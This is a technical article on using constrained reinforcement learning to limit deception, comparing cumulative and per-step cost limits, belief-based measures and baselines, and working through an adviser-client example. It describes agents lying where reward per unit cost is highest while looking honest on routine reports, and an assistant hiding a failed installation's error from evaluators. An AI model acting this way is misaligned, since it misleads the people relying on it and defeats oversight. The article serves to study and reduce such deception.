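# Cumulative and per-step limits on deception in constrained reinforcement learning

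## Constraints on an agent and the observer it can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Constrained reinforcement learning also limits a second quantity, called a cost, such as the risk of a collision. A designer can limit the total cost over a whole stretch of behaviour or the cost at each moment. Researchers have developed both kinds of limit mainly for physical hazards, but a designer can also use either to limit deception, with someone's false belief as the cost. This raises the question of whether limiting total deception is anything like limiting deception at each moment.

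### Two ways to write the limit

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process, which describes a sequence of decisions. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which must contain everything that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action $a_t$, the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives each action a probability in each state, so its choices can be random. Following the policy produces a run $\tau = s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots$, also called a trajectory or an episode. The designer usually makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate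 one.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a cost to every transition, that is, to every move from one state to the next, alongside the reward. With one kind of cost, the agent's problem, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) set it out in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\ldots\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[C_0+\gamma C_1+\gamma^2 C_2+\ldots\big]\le d .$$

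Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $C_t$ is the cost $C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ of the same step, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over runs, weighted by each run's probability under the policy. The number $d$ is the budget. If $C$ measures false belief, $d$ is a deception budget. It is an expected budget because it bounds an average, so a single run may exceed $d$ if other runs stay far enough below it.

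The state-wise version keeps the same reward and the same cost function and replaces the constraint with

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\le w\quad\text{for every transition in every run that } \pi \text{ can produce.}$$

The constraint applies the limit $w$ at every step of every run, not to a sum or an average, so a policy that breaks it even once is not allowed.

Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually cite Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the CMDP. The book offers a unified approach to problems in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimizes one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Routledge's listing for the book includes a chapter on flow and service control in a single-server queue, which is a natural setting for a cumulative constraint. Someone who runs a queue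 cares about the average delay, so one long delay does little harm if the others are short.

Zhao and colleagues argue that many of the constraints that matter most in practice are instantaneous and deterministic. A self-driving car can earn a high reward by going fast, but this makes it more likely to hit something. Whether it is about to do so depends on where the cars are now, not on its record over the past hour. In their other example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, and nothing it does later can make up for letting go too early. The state-wise formulation comes from earlier work (they cite papers from 2017 to 2019), but Zhao and colleagues describe their survey as the first review of the methods, and it gives the clearest statement of why anyone would want them.

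The CMDP and the state-wise version differ in two respects at once, which makes them easy to confuse. One choice is between a total and a step. The other is between an average over runs and a guarantee for each run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common formulations, and these include all four combinations:

| | On average over runs | In every run, with probability 1 |
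|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | Expected budget (the CMDP) | Per-run budget |
| **Cost at each step** | Limit on the average cost at each step | Per-step limit (the state-wise version) |

A limit on the cost of each step also limits the discounted total. If no step has a cost above $w$, the total cannot exceed $w + \gamma w + \gamma^2 w + \ldots = w/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, a per-step limit of 1 keeps the total at or below 10. *MDPO* (2026), a paper on agents that face several constraints together, shows that if the per-step threshold is no more than $(1-\gamma)$ times the budget, every policy that satisfies the state-wise constraint also satisfies the cumulative one. The reverse does not hold. An agent that incurs a cost of 10 at the first step and none afterwards stays within a budget of 10 but reaches ten times a per-step limit of 1. An agent that incurs a cost of 100 at the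 first step in one run out of ten, and none in the other nine, also stays within the budget if the budget applies to the expected total.

A per-step limit of 1 keeps the total within 10 only because discounting shrinks the later steps. Over a thousand undiscounted steps, the same limit allows a total of 1,000, so a designer who chooses a per-step limit without considering the length of the run guarantees little about the total.

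Work from 2026 shows that the gap matters in practice, at least for physical safety. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a driving policy can satisfy an expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour. For a similar reason, *Safe Score Matching* (2026) replaces the cumulative constraint with a safety condition that must hold at every step. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, score a learner by adding up the amounts by which the average cost of each decision exceeds a threshold, with no credit for decisions below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and two decisions have average costs of 0.9 and 0.1, their total is 1.0, the same as for two decisions at the threshold. This satisfies a cumulative limit of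 1.0, but Zuo and colleagues would record a violation of 0.4.

Cumulative limits are still reasonable for some problems. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that most CMDP methods use cumulative costs, and they consider the cost of a whole trajectory the natural quantity in some applications, such as resource allocation. Whether a cumulative limit suits deception depends largely on whether the harm builds up over many steps, as it seems to with a run of small exaggerations, or can come from a single step, as it seems to when somebody stakes their savings on one falsehood.

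### Observers, lies and deception

Deception, unlike a collision, requires an observer, meaning anyone who forms beliefs from what the agent does or states. A belief is a set of probabilities over the ways the world might be. For a yes-or-no question, it can be given as a single number. For example, a client may assign probability 0.9 to the claim that a fund is solvent. If the fund is insolvent, the client has a fairly firm false belief.

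How a statement changes an observer's belief depends on how much the observer trusts the speaker. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a naive observer, a listener who takes any fact the speaker discloses to be true with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a report that the fund is solvent leaves this observer 95% sure of it. People are often warier, and a client who knows that the adviser earns a commission has good reason to be.

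A designer who wants to limit deception has to distinguish it from lying, although people use the two words interchangeably in everyday speech. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by stating to someone else what the speaker believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement need not be false, and the hearer need not believe it. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to form or keep a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false, so a lie that leaves the hearer with no false belief does not deceive them.

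A true statement can deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him without lying. Silence can also deceive, as can a packed suitcase or a wedding ring on an unmarried person's finger. And a lie can fail to deceive. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false. The comrade happens to be there, so the guards end up with a true belief.

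A false statement can leave the hearer better informed. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, give this as one reason not to equate deception with false statements. They describe a speaker selling a house to a listener who must decide whether to view it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the roof will last fifteen years, the buyer fears it will last two, and the seller claims twenty. If the buyer accepts the claim, the buyer's error falls from thirteen years to five. A rule that counts false statements would penalize the seller for this but not Mary. Abdulhai and colleagues add that a speaker often has no time to give the whole truth, so some omissions are unavoidable, and a rule that penalized every omission would penalize nearly every conversation.

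The constraint should therefore limit what happens to the observer's beliefs. This departs from the definition used by many philosophers, who hold that deception must be intentional and use "mislead" for cases that may not be. A cost function that depends only on beliefs penalizes honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception. This loss of precision is probably tolerable, since an agent's intentions are at least as hard to establish as the observer's beliefs.

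Researchers on deceptive planning have included an observer's beliefs in a Markov decision process (MDP), usually to help the agent deceive. Ornik and Topcu introduced the belief-induced reward, which depends on both what an adversary believes and what the agent does, in *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018). *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) gives a simple example in which the agent collects its reward at a certain place only if the observer believes it is somewhere else, and otherwise receives a penalty. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) uses a "deceptive MDP" of this kind, in which the observer's beliefs are about the agent's true goal. To limit deception, a designer can keep most of this formulation but move the observer's beliefs from the reward to the cost.

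### An adviser and a client

In a constructed example, an adviser reports to a client on ten separate matters, one after another. The adviser knows the truth about each and chooses between a true report and a false one. The client believes every report completely and is therefore a naive observer with $\varepsilon = 0$. A false report gains the adviser 1 on each of the nine routine matters and 20 on the tenth, which is major. True reports gain nothing. Each false belief costs 1, whichever matter it concerns.

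In the model, a step is one report and a run is all ten. The state records which matters remain, what is true about them and what the client now believes. There is no discounting. An adviser who always tells the truth earns 0 at a cost of 0, and one who never does earns 29 at a cost of 10. Outcomes between these extremes depend on whether the client is protected by a budget $d$ for all ten reports together or a limit $w$ on each.

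The example makes two deliberate simplifications. First, the matters are separate and the client believes everything, so false reports and false beliefs match one to one, and cases like those of Mary and the seller of the house cannot arise. Second, the cost counts false beliefs regardless of their effect on the client. The 20 is the adviser's gain, and the client's loss on the major matter might be larger or smaller. Whether a designer should accept such a crude count is part of the separate problem of measuring belief error.

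Experimenters now build situations similar to this story. *The Point of No Return* (2026) puts language models into five situations in which deception would be advantageous, without instructing them to deceive. In one, the model acts as an investment adviser whose recommendations can serve the adviser's own interest. In another, it acts as a car seller who can choose what to disclose.

### Where a false belief differs from a collision

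Both constraints came to deception from engineering, and a false belief is an awkward thing to put where a collision used to be.

A false belief persists after the deception that caused it. Two cars that come too close are safe again, by the usual measures, once they move apart, but a client whom the adviser misled on the second matter is still wrong at the eighth, even if the adviser has told only the truth in between. Whether the adviser has broken a per-step limit at step eight depends on whether $C$ counts the creation of a false belief or every step on which the client holds one, which the state-wise formula does not specify. The choice also affects the total, since one early falsehood could add 1 or 9 to it.

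The adviser can also correct a deception by returning to the client and admitting that the second report was wrong, whereas the robot cannot put the glass back together. Costs in this literature generally don't account for corrections. Wachi and colleagues, for example, take every cost to lie between 0 and 1 and remark that their proofs rely on costs being positive, so the running total never falls and a correction does not reduce it. That may be right, since the client may have acted on the false report before it was corrected. But a designer who applied such costs to deception would be inheriting this choice from work on robots.

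Finally, nobody observes deception directly. Tomashevskiy computes the cost of a driving decision from the distance to the nearest vehicle, which a simulator knows exactly and a car can measure. Even so, his guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost estimate. Estimation is much harder for an agent that talks to people. Abdulhai and colleagues note that a speaker may not know what the listener believes or how the listener interprets the speaker. The 2026 path-planning work uses what it calls a proxy, inferred from how costly the agent's moves would be under each goal it might have. Either form of deception limit therefore constrains an estimate of the client's beliefs, and the client can be badly misled while the estimated deception stays low. This cannot happen in the example, because anyone who reads the reports knows what the client believes. With a real client, someone has to guess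 those beliefs and express the guess as a number before a limit can apply.

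## Turning an observer's false belief into a cost

### Belief as part of the state

In a CMDP, the cost $C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. This is enough for collisions, because the cars' positions determine whether they have collided, but it isn't enough for deception. Suppose two advisers have each finished a third report to their clients. They have the same papers on their desks and the same seven matters remaining, but one told the truth about the second matter and the other lied. If the state records only the physical situation, both advisers are in the same state and must incur the same cost, although only one of the clients holds a false belief.

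*Deception in Optimal Control* avoids this problem with a belief-induced reward, which treats the observer's belief as part of the state. The agent moves through pairs $(s,b)$ of a physical state and a belief. In Ornik and Topcu's running example, robbers head for one of several banks while the police guess which. Reaching the right bank earns the robbers 10 or −10, depending on the guess. A deception limit can use the same pairs, with a cost that depends on the belief before and after each step.

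The pairs form a Markov decision process only if the next belief depends on nothing earlier than the current pair and action. The police in the example meet this condition because at each move they keep their guess with probability $1-p$ and otherwise pick at random among the banks that the robbers' last move took them closer to. A client who stops listening after catching the adviser in two lies would not meet it unless the state also recorded the client's trust. Adding beliefs also increases the number of states. After ten reports the client can hold any of 1,024 combinations of true and false beliefs, and if beliefs are probabilities, the number of possible states is infinite.

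Sometimes the physical state is enough to approximate the observer's belief. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) models an observer who watches an agent travel and infers its destination by Bayes' rule, assuming that the agent prefers efficient routes. The cost of the path already travelled is the same for every destination, so it cancels, and the observer's prediction depends approximately on only the starting point and current position. A designer could therefore compute the prediction in advance for every point on the map. In this model, the observer makes the same prediction about an agent that wandered to a street corner as about one that walked straight there. The adviser's problem has no such shortcut, because a client who heard a lie on Tuesday still believes it on Friday.

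### One report, in numbers

Suppose a client gives probability $q$ to the claim that a fund is solvent, and the adviser reports that it is. For a naive observer, who trusts the report with probability $1-\varepsilon$, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$q' = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,q}{(1-\varepsilon)\,q+\varepsilon\,(1-q)} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a sceptical client starting at $q = 0.30$, the numerator is $0.95 \times 0.30 = 0.285$, the other term in the denominator is $0.05 \times 0.70 = 0.035$, and $q'$ is $0.285/0.320$, or about 0.89. A client who started at 0.50 would have reached 0.95. If the fund is insolvent, $q$ is the client's belief error, the probability given to the false answer, and the report has raised it by 0.59. Repeating the lie raises it from 0.89 to 0.99, because the rule counts a repetition as new evidence. The rule covers only what the speaker discloses,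 so the belief does not change if the adviser avoids the subject.

An agent needs to know a good deal about the client to do this sum, and Ornik and Topcu list three gaps in its knowledge:

- **What the observer thinks.** The agent may not know the current belief. It must then spread probability over the possible beliefs and plan for the average, and if it starts from the wrong probabilities the plan may do badly. The same lie that adds 0.59 to the error of a client at 0.30 adds only 0.09 to that of a client at 0.90.
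- **How the observer thinks.** The agent may not know the update rule. A client with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ would have moved only from 0.30 to 0.39. Here the agent can plan for the worst case among the rules it considers possible.
- **What the belief does to the reward.** If several reward functions are possible, the agent can assume the lowest reward at every step, which turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. Someone designing a deception limit would want the reverse, the highest cost that the client's belief could plausibly deserve.

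In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, the agent cannot read the observer's belief during a run and learns what the observer predicted only after the run ends. This feedback can be used to calculate a total for the run, but it comes too late to enforce a limit on each step.

### Message, change and level

Suppose a conversation lasts ten steps, the adviser tells the lie about the fund at step 2, and nobody corrects it. Let $e_t$ be the client's belief error just after step $t$. A designer could set the cost at each step to the number of false statements made, the change in belief error, $e_t - e_{t-1}$, or the belief error itself, $e_t$.

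| | Step 1 | Step 2 (the lie) | Each of steps 3 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief error | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.89 | |
| Message cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change cost | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Level cost | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 8.3 |

The cost for the message or the change is counted once, but the cost for the level is counted at every step until the end. The adviser didn't cause all of the 8.3, since the client's level was already 0.30 before the lie. Subtracting 0.30 from each of steps 2 to 10 leaves a total of 5.3 for those steps, still nine times the change cost.

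The effect of a budget therefore depends on whether the designer measures cost by level or by change. In a long conversation with a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost of a lasting error is up to ten times as high by level as by change, so switching from change to level without adjusting $d$ could tighten the budget tenfold. The choice also affects per-step limits. A limit of 0.7 permits the lie if cost is measured by change, but if it is measured by level, the lie breaks the limit at step 2 and the client's error stays above the limit for the rest of the conversation, even if the adviser never speaks again.

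The message is the easiest of the three to check, because checking it takes only the facts and a record of what the adviser said. But a penalty on false messages would not apply to Mary's true answer about her ex-boyfriend, and *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) shows that such a penalty can make communication worse. In the paper's model, a sender has private information about the world and wants the receiver to think the world is better than it is. The available language is imperfect, so the literally correct message is the sender's information plus some noise $x$, which the sender can see. In one of the paper's examples, a job applicant's grades and degrees are an imperfect record of true ability. The sender faces a lying cost, which grows with the squared distance between the message sent and the literally correct one, and a separate deception cost, which grows with the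 squared distance between the receiver's resulting belief and the sender's own.

A higher lying cost makes the sender exaggerate less but pass on more of the noise, so the receiver learns less. A higher deception cost makes the sender filter out more of the noise but exaggerate more. If the sender knows the state exactly, the state and the noise both have variance 1, and both cost weights are 1, their equations give an average exaggeration of 0.62 and a message that gives the noise 0.62 times the weight it gives the truth. Raising the lying weight to 10 cuts the exaggeration to 0.05 but raises the relative weight of the noise to 0.95. Raising the deception weight to 10 instead cuts the relative weight of the noise to 0.10 but raises the exaggeration to 0.91.

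The exaggeration does no harm here because the receiver expects it and corrects for it. A naive receiver would be misled, so the result does not justify exaggeration in general. It shows that a limit on false statements and a limit on false beliefs can push an agent in opposite directions, even when both are meant to promote honesty.

### Two published measures

Abdulhai and colleagues define deception by regret, which is the reward the listener would have got by acting on prior beliefs minus the reward the listener can expect after hearing the speaker. The speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, meaning the conversation left the listener worse off, and altruistic if it is negative. The formula they print subtracts in the opposite order, which would make helpful speakers deceptive, so the verbal definition is the one to use. The reward can be the outcome of a task, such as whether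 the buyer views a suitable house, or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared these measures with the judgments of 50 people, who rated short exchanges from 1 to 5 for deceptiveness. Regret about beliefs correlated with the ratings at 0.67 for a house sale, 0.25 for nutrition advice and 0.37 for small talk between colleagues. Regret about the task correlated less strongly in all three (0.34, 0.17 and 0.26). A combination of the two, learned by regression, correlated most strongly, at 0.70, 0.37 and 0.48. The low correlations for nutrition suggest that none of these measures captures everything people mean by deception. The researchers also leave open the hard case of a speaker who makes the listener's beliefs slightly worse overall but improves them on the points that matter for the decision.

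*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* keeps to beliefs and drops the listener's reward. Its measure, belief misalignment, applies to a conversation about $k$ facts, each true (1) or false (0), which form a list $\phi$. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs about these facts, $b^0$ before the speaker's first utterance and $b^{n}$ after the last of $n$ utterances. Then

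$$R_{\text{misalignment}}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b^{\,n}\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b^{\,0}\rVert_1\Big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the errors over all the facts. This is a change cost. The total change between the first belief and the last is the sum of the changes at each utterance, and all the intermediate beliefs cancel. Belief misalignment is therefore an endpoint measure, and a false belief that comes and goes in the middle of the conversation drops out.

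To see which measure people agree with most, the researchers had 20 annotators rate 60 dialogues, 15 from each of four tasks, and correlated the ratings with five measures. Belief misalignment had the highest correlation, at 0.788. Deceptive regret was second, at 0.738. It is the average size of the change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it, and is different from the regret defined above. Deception count, the share of utterances that a language model judges deceptive, reached 0.672. A count of falsehoods and a rating of each utterance had lower correlations.

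The order makes sense, since measures of the effect on the listener rank above measures of the message itself, but the gaps are small for only 60 dialogues. If the dialogues are treated as independent, a 95% interval around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, which includes both of the other figures. All the measures scored the same dialogues, so a paired comparison might separate them better. None of the five measures adds up the level of error over time, so the ratings provide no evidence on whether people think a lasting false belief is worse than a brief one.

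One of the paper's own dialogues shows why the direction of a belief change matters. A seller answers every question about a house truthfully, and the buyer goes from two wrong beliefs out of five to none. Belief misalignment is −0.67, but deceptive regret is 2, close to the top of its usual range for this task, because the buyer's beliefs moved a lot. The same dialogue also shows a problem with per-step costs. After the seller's first answer, the estimated beliefs have the buyer wrongly doubting that there is a backyard, which nobody had yet mentioned. After the second, they have the buyer no longer believing that the neighbourhood is quiet, although the seller had just said it was. Both errors disappear by the end, so they don't affect the endpoint measure. A per-step cost for each newly false belief would have counted against an honest seller twice, quite possibly because of mistakes by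 the language model that estimated the beliefs.

The formula has two features that a designer should probably not copy into a budget. First, it divides by $n$, so a lie scores lower in a longer conversation. The 0.59 from the fund becomes 0.30 per utterance over two utterances and 0.06 over ten. Second, it sums the errors over all the facts before subtracting, so a seller who corrects the buyer's mistake about the garage can deceive the buyer about the basement and still score zero.

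### Compared with what?

Penalizing the adviser for changing the client's belief requires a baseline, which is what the client would have believed without the adviser's act. Both measures use the client's prior belief, which conveniently avoids speculation about what might have happened. Silence and full disclosure are two other possible baselines, and they can give quite different results.

Suppose the client's error starts at 0.30, the fund is insolvent, and a truthful report would have reduced the error to 0.02. Measured from the prior, lying has a cost of 0.59 and silence a cost of 0, compared with 0.87 and 0.28 when measured from full disclosure. The silence baseline gives the same costs as the prior as long as nothing else would have changed the client's belief. But suppose the client would have read about the fund's collapse in Thursday's newspaper, and didn't look because the adviser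 had been reassuring. If the adviser had kept quiet, the client's error would have been close to 0 from Thursday on, so the silence baseline gives the lie a higher cost than the prior does. To use the silence baseline, the designer has to simulate what would have happened if the adviser had said nothing.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use a different kind of baseline, a reference policy. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Their evaluators see only part of what happened. In one example an assistant installs software, the installation fails, and the assistant hides the error message. Write $G$ for the true return of a run and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the return that the evaluator believes it had. The overestimation error is

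$$E^{+}=\max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}-G),$$

and a matching underestimation error covers mistakes in the other direction. If a clean log makes a failed installation worth 1 look as though it is worth 6, the overestimation error is 5. Lang and colleagues average these errors over runs and ask whether they are higher or lower than under the reference policy, which in their analysis is the policy that is truly best. Mistakes that evaluators would make even about the best policy are thus not held against the agent.

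The choice of baseline matters most for omissions. The 2025 dialogue paper presents a conversation between a charity worker and a donor as evidence that belief misalignment detects omissions. The worker never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children or that it lacks the staff the donor imagines. The deception count is 0, since no utterance is false, while belief misalignment is 0.25. But according to the belief estimates printed with the dialogue, the donor held both of those false beliefs before the worker spoke. With the prior as baseline, leaving them uncorrected adds no cost. The 0.25 comes entirely from two other beliefs that had become false by the end: that the charity's overheads are high, and that a community kitchen is not its next project. Both are unflattering to the charity, and the worker had described the kitchen at length. So the score is plausible but includes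 no penalty for the omissions the measure was supposed to detect. Penalizing only overestimates, as Lang and colleagues' $E^{+}$ does, would at least have excluded errors that work against the speaker.

A full-disclosure baseline would catch the worker's omissions, along with every other fact the worker had no time to mention. *ASSERT* (2026), a procedure for auditing generative AI systems, counts an incomplete answer as deceptive if it creates a material false impression, meaning one whose correction would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. For the adviser, the baseline would then be full disclosure on matters that could change the client's decisions and the prior belief on everything else, but someone would still have to list those matters. The word "creates" also makes it unclear whether the definition covers the charity worker's omissions, because the donor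 already held the false impressions.

### Whether intent should count

None of these costs depends on whether the agent meant to mislead. *ASSERT* deliberately excludes intent, arguing that nobody can identify it from a transcript. Lang and colleagues don't require intent either, but they cite Ward and colleagues (2023), whose definition of deception in causal models of games does include it.

The case for leaving intent out is fairly strong when the aim is to limit harm. Lang and colleagues prove that when evaluators see only part of what happens, training on their feedback can produce policies that look better than they are. This can happen without any plan to deceive, as long as the reward depends on what the evaluator believes. A limit that applied only to intended deception might miss it altogether.

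On the other hand, a cost based purely on the listener's beliefs holds the agent responsible for how the listener reacts. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue* acknowledges that belief misalignment can overstate deception when a listener misreads the speaker or reads too much into a small cue, and understate it when a listener refuses to be persuaded. An agent constrained only by this cost can lie without penalty to anyone who won't believe it. A message cost would penalize those lies, which is one reason to keep it alongside a belief cost.

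*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) disputes the premise that nobody can establish an artificial agent's intentions, and offers a definition of intention that can be tested on behaviour. The definition concerns the agent's reasons for its choice, and two of its conditions can be read from a causal diagram: the agent's decision must be able to influence the outcome, and the outcome must influence the agent's utility. These two conditions rule out very little in the adviser's case. Every report can influence what the client believes, and the client's belief affects what the adviser earns, so both conditions hold even when the adviser believes that the fund is solvent. A designer would therefore also have to test the adviser's reasons, using its behaviour, before assigning a cost.

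Bertomeu and Cheynel compare the receiver's belief with the sender's belief, not with the truth, which spares honest mistakes without defining intent. If the adviser is 90% sure that the fund is solvent and leaves the client 90% sure as well, the cost is zero, even if the fund fails the next day. But the designer then has to estimate two sets of beliefs instead of one, and the adviser has a reason not to investigate, because an adviser who never opens the fund's accounts can pass on a reassuring opinion at zero cost. *ASSERT* closes this loophole by judging answers against facts and documents that the auditor fixes in advance, so an adviser who was wrong in good faith incurs the same cost as one who lied.

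## How an agent spends an expected deception budget

Suppose the designer has chosen an imperfect cost for deception and set an expected budget $d$. The budget limits only the average total cost, so the agent still has to choose whom to deceive, about what and how often. An agent that maximizes reward makes these choices by a simple rule that tends to concentrate deception where it yields the most reward per unit of cost.

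### Choosing how often each act occurs

Optimizing a policy directly is awkward, because what the agent does now changes which states it reaches later. The usual approach is to solve for different unknowns. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. Altman's book calls these numbers occupation measures. If $R(s,a)$ and $C(s,a)$ are the average reward and cost of taking $a$ in $s$, the CMDP becomes

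$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a}x(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s',\qquad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)C(s,a)\le d .$$

Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there from $s$ after action $a$. Under the first constraint, the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. The second constraint is the budget. The objective and both constraints are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The online notes *Linear programming formulation* set out the discounted CMDP in the same way, with the budget as one extra constraint in an otherwise ordinary linear program.

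The solution also gives the policy. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $x(s,a')$ over all available actions $a'$. Savas and colleagues use this method to compute deceptive routes, with the observer's predictions built into the cost of each state. Their agent is trying to deceive, so the program finds the route on which the true destination seems least likely to the observer.

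The program for the adviser with ten matters has only ten unknowns. Each matter comes up once and there is no discounting, so the unknown for matter $i$ is $p_i$, the probability of a false report. If a false report on matter $i$ gains $g_i$ and counts $c_i$ toward the limit $d$, the adviser maximizes $\sum_i p_i g_i$ while keeping $\sum_i p_i c_i$ at or below $d$ and each $p_i$ between 0 and 1.

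### The multiplier and the ratio rule

The Lagrangian is a way to handle the budget by putting a price on it. Let $\lambda\ge 0$ be the charge for each unit of cost. The adviser's problem becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\lambda)=\sum_i p_i\,(g_i-\lambda c_i)+\lambda d .$$

Each $p_i$ now appears in its own term, so the adviser can decide each matter separately. If $g_i/c_i$ is greater than $\lambda$, the term grows with $p_i$, so the adviser always makes a false report. If $g_i/c_i$ is less than $\lambda$, the adviser tells the truth. If the two are equal, all probabilities are equally good, and the budget determines which one the adviser uses. The right $\lambda$ is the value at which the adviser uses exactly the budget $d$ on average, or zero if the adviser would not use the whole budget anyway.

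This $\lambda$ is the multiplier, the reward that the agent would gain from one more unit of permitted cost. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, mention that it is usually interpreted as a price. With several budgets, each has its own multiplier, as in Zhao and colleagues' general form.

In longer problems, one decision affects the next, so the gain and the cost must include everything that follows. A lie at step 2 that forces the adviser to tell another at step 5 carries the cost of both. If deceiving now adds $\Delta R$ to the expected reward over the rest of the run and $\Delta C$ to the expected cost, the agent deceives when $\Delta R/\Delta C>\lambda$. Wachi and colleagues point out that when reward and cost have the same discount factor, the value of the reward plus a multiple of the cost is the value of the reward plus the same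 multiple of the value of the cost. For a fixed $\lambda$, the agent therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $R-\lambda C$.

An optimal agent rarely needs to randomize. If two matters are both exactly at the margin, the agent can shift probability of deception from one to the other, without changing total cost or total reward, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves for long-run averages that an agent with $K$ constraints never has to randomize in more than $K$ states, provided that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) gives a similar result for discounted totals. With one deception budget, some optimal policy therefore randomizes in at most one state and either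 always deceives or never deceives in each of the others.

### The adviser's solution

The adviser gains 20 per unit of deception on the major matter and 1 per unit on each of the nine routine ones, so it spends its budget on the major matter first.

| Budget $d$ | Chance of a false report on the major matter | Expected false reports on routine matters | Gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
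| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20 | between 1 and 20 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 9 | 29 | 0 |

With a budget of 0.5, the adviser tells the truth on the first nine matters and then lies with probability 0.5 on the tenth, where the most is at stake. Spreading the budget evenly, with a 5% chance of a false report on each matter, would earn only 1.45. Under either strategy, an auditor who picked one report at random would have a 5% chance of finding a falsehood. Under the first strategy, a client who judged the adviser by the first nine reports would find no falsehoods.

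With a budget of 1.5, the adviser always lies about the major matter and has half a unit left. It can use this to lie about one routine matter with probability one half, or spread it over all nine, since they have the same ratio. The multiplier has fallen from 20 to 1 because another unit of budget now allows only a routine falsehood. At a budget of exactly 1, the multiplier can take any value from 1 to 20, because a slightly smaller budget would reduce the adviser's reward at a rate of 20 per unit, while a slightly larger one would increase it at a rate of 1 per unit.

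The multiplier measures how much reward the adviser loses when a designer tightens the budget. Cutting the budget from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the adviser's reward by 2, while cutting it from 1.5 to 1.4 lowers it by only 0.1. But the second cut hardly helps the client, because the adviser is still certain to make the false report on the major matter.

A designer who wants to permit a given amount of deception has to state the amount. Using the multiplier as a fixed penalty for each false belief would be simpler, but it would not determine how often the adviser lies. At a penalty of 19 the adviser always lies about the major matter, at 21 it never does, and at 20 it is indifferent, so no fixed penalty makes it lie exactly half the time.

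Something similar seems to have happened in a user study by Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), reported in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. Seven specialists in planning and robotics programmed a simulated self-driving car to break a rule about considerate speed at most once on average, and never to drive fast in heavy pedestrian traffic. Each did the task twice, once by editing the car's reward and once by setting penalties and a tolerance (an expected budget). With the tolerance, every policy reached exactly one violation and was as fast as the rules allowed. With edited rewards, most policies were either too aggressive or slower than necessary, and the task took 45 minutes on average instead of 24. The sample is small, but the results are in the direction the theory predicts.

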